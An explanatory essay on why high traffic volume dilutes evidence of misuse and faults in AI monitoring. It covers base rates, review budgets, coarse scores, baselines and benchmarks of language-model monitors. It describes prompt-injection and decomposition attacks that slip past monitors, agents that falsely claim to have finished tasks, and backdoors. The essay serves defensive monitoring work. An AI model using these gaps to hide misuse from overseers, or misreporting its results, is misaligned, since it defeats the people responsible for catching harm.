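# Signal Dilution in AI Monitoring: How Routine Traffic Hides Misuse and Faults

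## What a monitor of an AI system does, and how volume can defeat it

A monitor of an AI system is software that reads the system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores them for signs of misuse or faults. Companies use monitors on chatbots and, increasingly, on agents, which use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. Nearly all the traffic a monitor reads is legitimate. Signal dilution is the loss of detectable evidence of misuse or faults because there is so much more legitimate activity. The phrase is not an established technical term, but designers of computer security systems had already run into the problem in the 1980s.

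ChatGPT alone now receives billions of messages a day. In September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use the chatbot every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The message counts are older. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* gives 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second, up from 1 billion a day in December 2024. Soon afterwards Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, gave more than 3 billion messages a day from about 700 million weekly users. If the average user still writes as often, 1.2 billion users would send about 5 billion messages a day, or roughly 60,000 a second. This extrapolation could be too low, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, or too high, because a growing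 service also has many new users.

Other companies' software uses the same models through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI (2025) announced at its 2025 developer conference that the interface handled 6 billion tokens a minute, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. In a later count by OpenAI, it handled more than 15 billion. Counts of agent runs are harder to find, and a run is a poor unit because one instruction can set off a great many actions. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, describes OpenAI's Dots, which keep working after the first instruction and hand parts of the work to sub-agents.

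### From request to response

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose AI agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Suppose an applicant uploads a document with hidden text that instructs the agent to email other clients' credit files to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

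The bank's systems first have to log the event. A full log contains the applicant's message, the document, the model's written reasoning and every tool call, which is a request by the model to run a program such as a database query or an email client. These records are called the trajectory of the run. Bishop (1989), in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, separated logging, the recording of information, from auditing, the analysis of what the log contains. Auditing can only analyze what was logged, so if the bank does not record tool calls, no later stage can recover the email.

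Next, a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) or a second language model reads the trajectory and gives it a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83, for how strongly it resembles a harmful run. The bank has set a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an event. With a threshold of 0.80, the monitor flags this run and raises an alert, but with a threshold of 0.85, the run would appear only in the log.

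Triage sorts the alerts by urgency before anyone investigates them, so that a possible leak of credit files goes ahead of an abusive message. A reviewer then opens the trajectory and decides what happened. This can require knowledge of the field as well as skill with alerts, since, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, a reviewer at the bank may have to tell a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one. The bank acts only after this review. It cancels the email if it is still waiting to be sent, suspends the agent, closes the applicant's account, or changes the filter that let the document in.

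Some monitors instead score a model's output while the model is producing it and stop the response immediately, without a reviewer. This prevents harm that a later review could only discover, but every false alarm cuts off a legitimate customer's response. Delay matters more when damage accumulates quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

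### What monitors look for

The most familiar target of monitoring is misuse by users, such as a customer asking a chatbot for working malware, and much of the evidence is in the request. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the request may be innocent and the evidence is in what the agent did. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an attack in which text hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's agent Comet to a user's banking site to extract the login details. Service faults may involve no offender and no single bad event. For example, a model's answers may become slightly worse without any one of them being bad enough for a reviewer to call faulty. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists this slow degradation from model drift among the things to detect, along with patterns of misuse and near misses.

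A monitor can search for any of these in two ways. It can compare events with known patterns, such as the wording of earlier prompt injections or a sequence of commands that earlier intruders used. This works well on documented attacks but poorly on new ones. It can also build a baseline, a statistical description of normal traffic, and flag departures from it. This method can catch new attacks, but it also flags legitimate users who do something new and misses attackers whose behaviour stays within the normal range.

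Both methods come from computer security. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes judging users against their normal behaviour. It is a study of how a customer could make better use of its audit trails, the records that its mainframes already kept for accounting. The study assumed that one could establish "normal" ranges for such things as a job's time of day, its duration, and the programs and files it used. A security officer would then look at the exceptions. The study also proposed an immediate report once the number of failed logins from one port passed a threshold within a given time.

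James P. Anderson Co. ranked three kinds of insider by how hard they are to detect. A masquerader, who uses somebody else's account, changes that account's pattern of activity. A legitimate user who abuses his own access may do nothing that looks unusual. A clandestine user who has seized control of the machine can avoid the audit trail entirely. According to the study, no statistically satisfactory method was likely to catch a legitimate user who extracted two records more than he should. The study also noted that the time of use can't reveal abuse by someone who normally works at any hour of any day. This was already signal dilution, on machines with a tiny fraction of today's traffic. Most systems of the time did not record failed logins, because with so many users the records would have consumed too many resources.

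SRI, a research institute in California, began work on a statistical system for detecting insider misuse in 1983. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, the US Navy funded SRI in 1985 to build a prototype of the Intrusion Detection Expert System, the first to combine statistical techniques with rules in one application. The timeline also lists Dorothy Denning's 1986 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which set out the basic mechanics of behavioural analysis and which many regard as the founding paper of the field. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a retrospective on SRI's projects, describes lasting difficulties, including too many false positives and false negatives, profiles that change over time, and insiders who can train a profile to accept what it should reject. It says AI may help to rank alerts and summarise complex events but probably will not remove the underlying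 problems. This is the opinion of experienced practitioners, not a measurement. Language models can read the meaning of a request, which the systems of the 1980s could not, but these difficulties do not depend on that ability.

### The basic measures

The following table shows an invented day on which a monitor reads one million requests, of which 1,000 are truly harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
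|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate (or prevalence) is the share of all events that are harmful or faulty, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of these bad events that the monitor flags, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that it flags, 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are bad, 900 of 10,890, or about 8%.

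The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a monitor flags, while precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A monitor can therefore have a false-positive rate of 1% and still be wrong in 92% of its alerts. With a higher threshold, the monitor flags fewer requests, both legitimate and harmful, so reviewers see fewer false alarms but more harm is missed.

The table omits the review budget, which is the number of flagged events that people or costly models can examine in a given time. If the company can examine 1,000 alerts a day and picks them at random, its reviewers will open about 83 harmful requests. That is about 8% of all harmful requests, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. Good triage raises that share if the scores or other details separate the harmful alerts from the rest.

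### Three ways in which volume hides a signal

In the table, false alarms outnumber true ones by eleven to one because there are so many legitimate requests that the monitor could wrongly flag. The monitor has found most of the harm, but each alert on its own is weak evidence. A more accurate second check on the flagged events would help distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, as would further evidence about the same account that would be improbable if the user were honest.

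An average can also hide a change that affects few requests. Suppose that 2% of a service's million daily requests fail for ordinary reasons, and an update then breaks all 500 daily requests from one small customer. That customer's failure rate rises from 2% to 100%, but the overall rate rises only from 2.00% to about 2.05%. If the overall rate normally varies by a tenth of a percentage point from day to day, nobody watching it will notice the increase, and no alert will reach a reviewer. The remedy is to measure smaller groups separately or to compare each user with that user's own past.

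Finally, reviewers can run out of capacity, so that they read events too late or not at all. With 10,890 alerts a day and a budget of 1,000 reviews, a team that reads alerts in order of arrival falls behind by 9,890 every day. After ten days, a new alert joins a queue of 98,900 and waits about 99 days. Even a monitor with perfect precision would fail if true alerts arrived faster than reviewers could read them. To address this, the company needs a larger review budget, a better order for reading alerts, or automatic action on the clearest cases.

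A remedy for one of these failures can do nothing for another, or make it worse. More reviewers would not find the customer whose service is broken. Measuring the failure rate separately for 1,000 groups would, but if each group's alarm goes off by chance on one day in a hundred, the company would get about ten false alarms a day. Raising the threshold shortens the queue partly by discarding true alerts.

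### Why agents are costly to monitor

An agent that reads and writes files needs closer watching than one that only answers questions, and agents are increasingly used to take actions. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, grew from 27% of the tools that agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Logging is the first expense. The paper argues that storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be too expensive for the bank to be practical. Different companies also hold the records and do not share them, so the bank could not get a complete trajectory just by paying more.

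The computation also costs money, because the monitor is often a language model that has to read much of what the agent read and wrote. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its real-time output classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that it later cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the expensive analysis for the small share that the light check flags. Computation therefore looks like the easiest expense to reduce, at least for a company able to do the engineering.

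The effort needed for review has not fallen in the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of the staff experience burnout. Agents add to the load by producing work faster than people can check it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That review is for ordinary quality control, not for finding misuse, but both tasks take time from people who understand what the agent was doing.

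One response is to monitor agents less and instead confine them to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and limit what they can do. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits are useful, but answer that they work only for failures people can predict, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. They recommend tiers of monitoring, with detailed logs and heavy monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications and much less for one that summarises meeting notes. They also cite network engineers, who learned to log perhaps one packet in a thousand.

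Sampling of that kind works well for estimating totals but poorly for catching rare events. A one-in-a-thousand sample of the hypothetical day above would keep, on average, one harmful request. Tiers avoid this loss when the stakes are known in advance, but an agent's apparent task doesn't reliably show how high they are. The same paper describes a failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which an attacker could email it instructions to send out a user's sensitive files without the user clicking anything.

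## Why false alarms outnumber real ones when misuse is rare

Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 9 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 of the legitimate ones. Fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the company needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days to find the nine harmful requests.

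### Bayes' theorem applied to alerts

Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability theory, gives precision, the probability that a flagged event is harmful, from the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is correctly flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is incorrectly flagged. In the example, *b* is 0.000001, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so precision is about 0.09%.

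The same theorem is easier to reason with in terms of odds, the number of harmful events for each legitimate one:

odds after an alert = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f*

The first term is the prior odds, meaning the odds that an event is harmful before anyone knows whether the monitor has flagged it. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely an alert is for a harmful event than for a legitimate one. Here the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000,000 and the likelihood ratio is 900, so the odds after an alert are 900 to 1,000,000, or about 1 to 1,100. The alert is strong evidence, but harm was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely.

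The monitor in the earlier table of one million requests had a likelihood ratio of only 90, yet its precision was 8%, because one request in a thousand was harmful.

If the company raised its monitor's recall to 100%, it would find one more harmful request a day, but precision would barely change because the likelihood ratio would rise only from 900 to 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would multiply the ratio by ten. For half of all alerts to be correct, the ratio would have to be a million, which at 90% recall allows only nine false alarms among 10 million legitimate requests.

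A monitor with low precision can still be worth running if the harm is grave enough or a second check is easy enough. But the company could hardly justify closing a customer's account over a single alert when more than 99.9% of alerts are false.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People often ignore the base rate when they judge probabilities, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

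Axelsson then imagined a small site with about two dozen users, whose Unix machines produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, or a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are still real. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches everything. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day and at that rate would get about 100 false alarms for its two real ones. One officer might have time to look at 100 alarms, but Axelsson expected the officer would learn to ignore them.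 He concluded that the main limit on an intrusion detector is how well it suppresses false alarms, and that at such a site its false-positive rate must be below 1 in 100,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a fuller version published in 2000, compares this requirement with published results for detectors of the time, using the most favourable figures wherever the publications gave a range. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. None of the detectors that looked for departures from normal behaviour met the requirement, but some others came close, including the best one in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are in practice. US export restrictions prevented him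 from checking the data. He also wrote that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet.

The least certain part of the argument is how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The conclusion that a detector with 2% precision is useless depends on security staff having a similarly low tolerance, although the arithmetic does not.

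According to a later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies that set a waiting time as a compromise.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Even if misuse grows in proportion to traffic, so that the base rate and precision stay the same, the number of alerts grows, while the number of reviewers may not.

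### A fixed review budget

Suppose a monitor's scores for legitimate requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve shifted 3 standard deviations higher. Reviewers can examine 1,000 alerts a day, so the company sets the threshold at the score that about 1,000 requests exceed each day. Nearly all traffic is legitimate, so this threshold depends almost entirely on the legitimate scores.

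| Requests a day | Share reviewers can examine | Threshold (standard deviations above the legitimate mean) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 4.75 | 4% |

The monitor separates harmful from legitimate requests equally well in every row. Recall falls because the company has to raise the threshold to keep alerts at 1,000. To keep recall at 75%, it would have to review 1% of its traffic. That is 100,000 alerts a day at 10 million requests, and 10 million alerts a day at a billion requests.

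Precision can improve even as monitoring misses more harmful requests. If one request in a million is harmful and reviewers check 1,000 alerts a day, they find two or three of the 10 harmful requests when traffic is 10 million requests a day. At a billion requests a day, they find about 40 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Precision rises from about 0.24% to 4%, but the number of harmful requests missed each day rises from about 8 to about 960. A company that tracked only the precision of its alerts would think its monitoring had improved.

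These figures depend heavily on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme scores are. With normal distributions, the likelihood ratio keeps rising as the threshold rises, from 75 in the first row to about 40,000 in the last. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails. If both groups' scores follow Laplace distributions, with means still 3 standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio never exceeds about 70, however high the threshold, and recall falls from 64% at 100,000 requests to 0.7% at 10 million and 0.007% at a billion. If instead no legitimate request scored above the average harmful one, a threshold at that average would flag half of the harmful requests and nothing else, so recall would never fall below 50% as legitimate traffic grew.

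A company can measure the tail of the legitimate scores from its own traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is legitimate. It usually has too few confirmed harmful requests to measure how their scores are distributed, so it may know how many alerts a threshold will produce but not how many harmful requests it will miss.

### Choosing a metric

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The monitor at the start of this section makes about 10,001 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A monitor that never flagged anything would make only 10 mistakes and have an accuracy of 99.9999%.

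F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. It depends on the base rate because precision does. The same monitor has an F1 of 0.95 on a test set in which half of the requests are harmful, but 0.002 in the company's traffic. A monitor that flags every request gets 0.67 on the balanced test set, even though it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

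The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful event scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area does not depend on the base rate, but it covers false-positive rates up to 100%, while a company with 1,000 reviews for 10 million requests can use only the part of the curve below 0.01%. The monitors with normal and Laplace scores both have an area of 0.98, but at 10 million requests a day the normal one finds 24% of the harm and the Laplace one finds 0.7%.

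Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is a better measure, because it does not change with the base rate and the company can choose the false-positive rate to match its review budget. The rate has to be low because at 10%, the normal and Laplace monitors both find 96% of harmful requests, so a test at that rate would not show the difference between them.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) reports the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, so anyone can calculate precision for their own base rate. The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-positive rates, with a correlation of −0.54. When asked to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer explicit safety violations but raised many more false alarms, which is usually a bad trade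 where misuse is rare.

### Results from recent benchmarks

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates precision for a base rate other than that of its own test set, which is unusual. The benchmark has 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories, in pairs that carry out the same task ethically and unethically. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical action and has to predict whether one will follow. The researchers use a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in studies of real chatbot use, but acknowledge that this is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. At 8%, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be right in only 44% of its alerts.

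The researchers required a monitor to miss at most 25% of unethical trajectories and to have a precision of at least 70% when 8% of trajectories were unethical. No model met both conditions. Google's Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but its precision was 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%. Gemma3-27B still had the higher F1 on the balanced test set, at 0.84 against 0.82. The small model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct had an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the score it would get by flagging everything. It outscored gpt-oss-120B, which had a precision of 90% at the 8% base rate but an F1 of only 0.455 because it missed 62% of unethical trajectories.

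Other tests of monitors also use base rates of a few percent. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for rogue agents at a base rate of 8.1%. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated references and estimates their precision at a base rate of 2%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when they have failed. Its detector flags 10% of runs and finds 72% of these failures. Half of its alerts are correct, which implies that about 7% of the runs were failures of this kind. The table gives each monitor's likelihood ratio, calculated from the published figures, and the precision it would have if only one event in a thousand were bad.

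| Monitor | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the study | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, *PreAct-Bench* | 95 | 89% (base rate 8%) | 9% |
| LLMJudge, *StepShield* | 17 | 60% (8.1%) | 1.7% |
| Detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 13 | 50% (about 7%) | 1.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, *PreAct-Bench* | 6 | 35% (8%) | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, *HALLMARK* | 5 | 9.3% (2%) | 0.5% |
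| GPT-5.1, *HALLMARK* | 2 | 4.0% (2%) | 0.2% |
| StaticGuard, *StepShield* | 1.1 | 8.9% (8.1%) | 0.1% |

The studies set different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors, but it shows that a high base rate can account for much of a monitor's good precision. If one event in a million were bad, even with a likelihood ratio of 95, only about one alert in 10,000 would be correct. Good precision is easier to achieve for common faults than for rare misuse, so a company whose agents wrongly claim success in 7% of runs can make good use of a detector with a likelihood ratio of 13.

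Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid precision and F1 because misuse makes up a far larger share of a benchmark than of real traffic. They argue that a company's capacity for review determines how many false alarms it can handle, and that the company can set its threshold from legitimate traffic alone, without knowing how common misuse is. They report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

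Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and one set mixes unrelated benign requests into these attacks. Others contain prompt injections. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which scored each message from 1 to 10. A monitor that read the conversation so far and judged the agent's current action had a recall of 94% on decomposition attacks and 99.7% on injections. A similar monitor that judged the intent of the tasks as a whole had a recall of 96% on decomposition attacks, but its area under the ROC curve on injections was 0.52, little better than guessing.

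Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag came at a useful time, after the agent first committed to something harmful but before the tool call that completed the harm. The monitor that judged actions first flagged within this window in 95% of injections but only 43% of decomposition attacks, for which the best monitor reached 50%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

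Neither benchmark resembles mass traffic. A 10% false-positive rate on 10 million legitimate requests a day would produce a million false alarms, a thousand times as many as 1,000 reviews can cover. A base rate of 8% would mean 800,000 harmful requests a day. If the monitor that judged actions had the full 10% false-positive rate it was allowed on decomposition attacks, its likelihood ratio would be about 9. Its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% could be much lower, and 583 benign transcripts are too few to measure it.

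### Scores too coarse for a usable threshold

Raising the alert threshold lowers the false-positive rate only if some legitimate events that were previously flagged score below the new threshold. Pramod and colleagues explain that if a share φ of benign transcripts gets the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ. This minimum was 63% on injections for the monitor that judged overall intent, and 86% for another monitor, so neither could meet a false-positive limit of 10%, let alone 0.01%.

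Even a much lower minimum false-alarm rate can be too high for mass traffic. Suppose a monitor scores requests from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one in 200 legitimate requests. At 10 million requests a day, about 50,000 legitimate requests score 10. Reviewers with time for 1,000 alerts a day have to choose at random among all the requests that scored 10, so they will open about 2% of the harmful ones.

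A finer score can break these ties. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores per message for the models they ran themselves, which gives 46 possible values instead of 10. For specialised safety classifiers, they used the probability that the model assigned to the answer "unsafe", which can take many more values. But finer scores help only if the added precision reflects real differences in risk, and averaging doesn't lower the score of a legitimate request that gets a 10 every time.

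### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

The benign injection transcripts help explain the 63% floor. In these transcripts, the agent receives a malicious instruction, refuses it, and finishes the user's task. A monitor that judges the conversation's content reads the same malicious words whether or not the agent obeys them.

Pramod and colleagues built a similar control for decomposition attacks by copying the beginning of each attack and then having the agent refuse. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of these copies on most models. If recall stays near 94%, the likelihood ratio against the copies is only 2 to 3.4. These flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect harm an agent has done, but a company looking for users with harmful intentions might want some of them.

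Innocent security testers pose the same problem. A tester hired by a bank may ask a model to scan the bank's network for weaknesses, write code to exploit one and try to obtain a password. A criminal attacking the bank may make the same requests. If both are equally likely to write this text, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

Suppose that 10,000 of the company's 10 million daily requests come from security testers, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful requests, 0.01% of ordinary ones and 60% of the testers' requests. Each day it raises about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic and 6,000 on security testing. Its likelihood ratio is almost 1,300 when harmful requests are compared with all harmless traffic, which seems excellent, but only 1.5 when they are compared with the testers' requests. Eliminating every false alarm on ordinary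 traffic would still leave 6,000 a day.

Raising the threshold may not help much either, because testers' requests are among the last legitimate ones to fall below it. Such requests are also a reason to expect legitimate scores in real traffic to have a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

In 1999, Axelsson warned designers against any rule with even a remote chance of reacting to benign activity, including activity that did not yet exist when they wrote the rule. StaticGuard, the pattern-based monitor in *StepShield*, shows the danger, since it flagged 86% of rogue trajectories but also 78% of legitimate ones. However, following the warning strictly would mean having no rule against hacking, because legitimate security testers hack too. To separate testers from attackers, the company needs information that differs between them, such as whether the target's owner has authorised the test.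 A claim in the request itself is weak evidence, because an attacker can make the same claim.

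## How baselines of normal traffic hide small changes

If a few hundred new accounts start asking about the same piece of network equipment, each request may look ordinary and get a low score. A company can detect such a change, or a slight decline in the quality of a model's answers, only by comparing its traffic with a baseline. The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation, which on a large service can be bigger than the change.

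### Building a baseline

The company first chooses what to measure. It can count requests, new accounts or tool calls, or it can track a rate, such as the share of requests that fail or the share of conversations that a classifier assigns to each topic. It then chooses an interval, such as an hour, and collects several weeks of history.

Traffic has daily and weekly cycles, so a baseline averaged over all hours can hide a surge in a quiet hour. Suppose a service normally gets 20,000 requests in the hour after 4 a.m. and 100,000 in the hour after 2 p.m. If a program sends 40,000 extra requests in the hour after 4 a.m., the total of 60,000 is within the service's usual range but three times what is normal for that hour. One solution is to keep a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week and adjust them all as the service grows.

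The usual score for a deviation is the number of standard deviations between the observed value and the expected one:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *x* is the new count, *μ* is the average for that hour of the week and *σ* is the standard deviation. If Mondays at 2 p.m. average 100,000 requests with a standard deviation of 4,000, a count of 114,000 has a score of 3.5. Many companies would flag anything above 3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a score exceeds 3 by chance about once in 740 intervals, so an hourly measure would give about one false alarm a month.

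The period used to set a baseline can affect the result a great deal. Ookla, which measures network performance, studied problem reports that American users sent to its outage tracker Downdetector over 471 days, from January 2025 to April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service had more than ten times its own median number of daily reports for the whole period. Claude had 39 such days in the first quarter of 2026 and ChatGPT had two, although ChatGPT had four of the five largest days in the data. But reports about Claude were close to zero for about the first 195 days, until mid-July 2025, so its median probably comes from one of the quieter days after that. Some of the 39 days may reflect growth in users more than growth in failures.

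A baseline also covers only what the company measures. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that when a model's answer is worse than usual, the provider still returns a valid response and the customer's software logs a success, so the error rate does not change.

### How the detectable excess grows with volume

If a service gets an average of *N* independent events a day, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √*N*. At 10,000 events a day the standard deviation is 100, so it takes 300 extra events to reach a threshold of three standard deviations. At 1 million events a day it takes 3,000. A hundred times as much traffic can therefore hide ten times as many extra events, although the excess needed to reach the threshold falls from 3% of traffic to 0.3%.

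A holiday, a news story or a new product changes what many people do on the same day, so real events are not independent. If these influences make normal traffic vary by 5% a day, the standard deviation of the count becomes √(*N* + (0.05*N*)²). The table gives the excess needed to reach three standard deviations.

| Events a day | Random variation only | With 5% daily variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | about 1,500 |
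| 1 million | 3,000 | about 150,000 |
| 100 million | 30,000 | about 15 million |

Above 400 events a day, the 5% variation is larger than the random variation, and on a large service it accounts for almost all of the total variation. The excess needed for detection then stays at about 15% of traffic, however large the service becomes. A burst of 2,000 malicious requests would be detectable on a service with 10,000 requests a day but not on one with a million.

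Even these figures are optimistic, because if the excess exactly equals the threshold, ordinary variation will take the count below it about half of the time. To trigger an alarm on 98% of days, the excess would have to be five standard deviations, or about 250,000 events on a service with a million a day.

Big failures are still easy to see. On February 12, 2026, a faulty update caused some of ChatGPT's servers to reject requests, and OpenAI (2026) reports that successful conversation requests fell by about 35% for five minutes. That would be a drop of seven standard deviations on a service with a standard deviation of 5%. A failure that affects only a small group may not be visible in the same measure. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) notes that the availability figures on its status page combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's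 experience may differ.

To detect smaller changes, a company can try to reduce the ordinary variation. Better forecasts help, for example by accounting for public holidays. Tracking the failure rate instead of the number of failures also helps, because a holiday lowers both failures and requests. The company can compare servers that receive similar traffic at the same time, since a news story should affect them all about equally.

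### Splitting traffic into groups

If the extra events all come from one part of the traffic, the company can measure that part separately. Suppose it divides a million daily requests into 100 equal groups, each of which varies by 5%. An excess of about 1,500 requests in one group reaches the threshold, compared with 150,000 for the total. But if the excess is spread evenly over the groups, each rises by the same percentage as the total, so splitting the traffic barely helps.

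The groups therefore have to match the cause of the change. Separate figures for each account can reveal a stolen password, and figures for each server can reveal a faulty machine. Splitting traffic by region may expose a network problem, and splitting it by task may expose an update that makes the model worse only at coding.

OpenAI split its traffic this way in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that neither the company's own use of Codex nor its main product measures immediately showed a problem. The team trained models to predict from hour to hour whether users would keep using Codex, using factors such as software version, operating system, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly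 worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed.

The investigation also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. A new feedback command, which let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it, helped the team examine more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline, and some of the complaints may have had other causes, such as longer conversations.

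Splitting traffic into groups becomes harder when a company doesn't know which groups matter. With 50 regions, 20 tasks and 10 types of hardware, there are 10,000 combinations, so a million daily requests average 100 per combination. Random variation is then 10% of a group's traffic, and that traffic would have to rise by about a third to reach the threshold. New groups have no history to compare against. Keeping records for each account also raises privacy problems that a company-wide total does not.

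### Correcting for many tests

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would produce about 13 false alarms a day across 10,000 groups. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the company accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm on a given day, the acceptable chance for each group is 0.0005%. This raises the threshold to about 4.4 standard deviations, so a group's excess must be almost 50% larger to trigger an alarm.

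The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. For each group, the company calculates a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least as large if nothing is wrong, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* groups and a limit of *q*, it finds the last p-value in the list that is no greater than *q* times its position divided by *m*, and flags every group up to and including that one. With 10,000 groups and a limit of 10%, a lone deviation is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.00001, but if ten groups deviate together, p-values of at most 0.0001 are enough to flag all ten. The standard guarantee requires the groups to be independent or to depend on each other in certain positive ways. Groups in real traffic can depend on each other, since one news story can set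 off alarms in hundreds of them.

A monitor that tracks many quantities in a model's internal activity at once faces the same problem. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training to make a model abandon its safety rules. Their monitor tracks the directions in the model's internal activity that additional training changed most. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest values so far and flags any input whose value falls outside that range.

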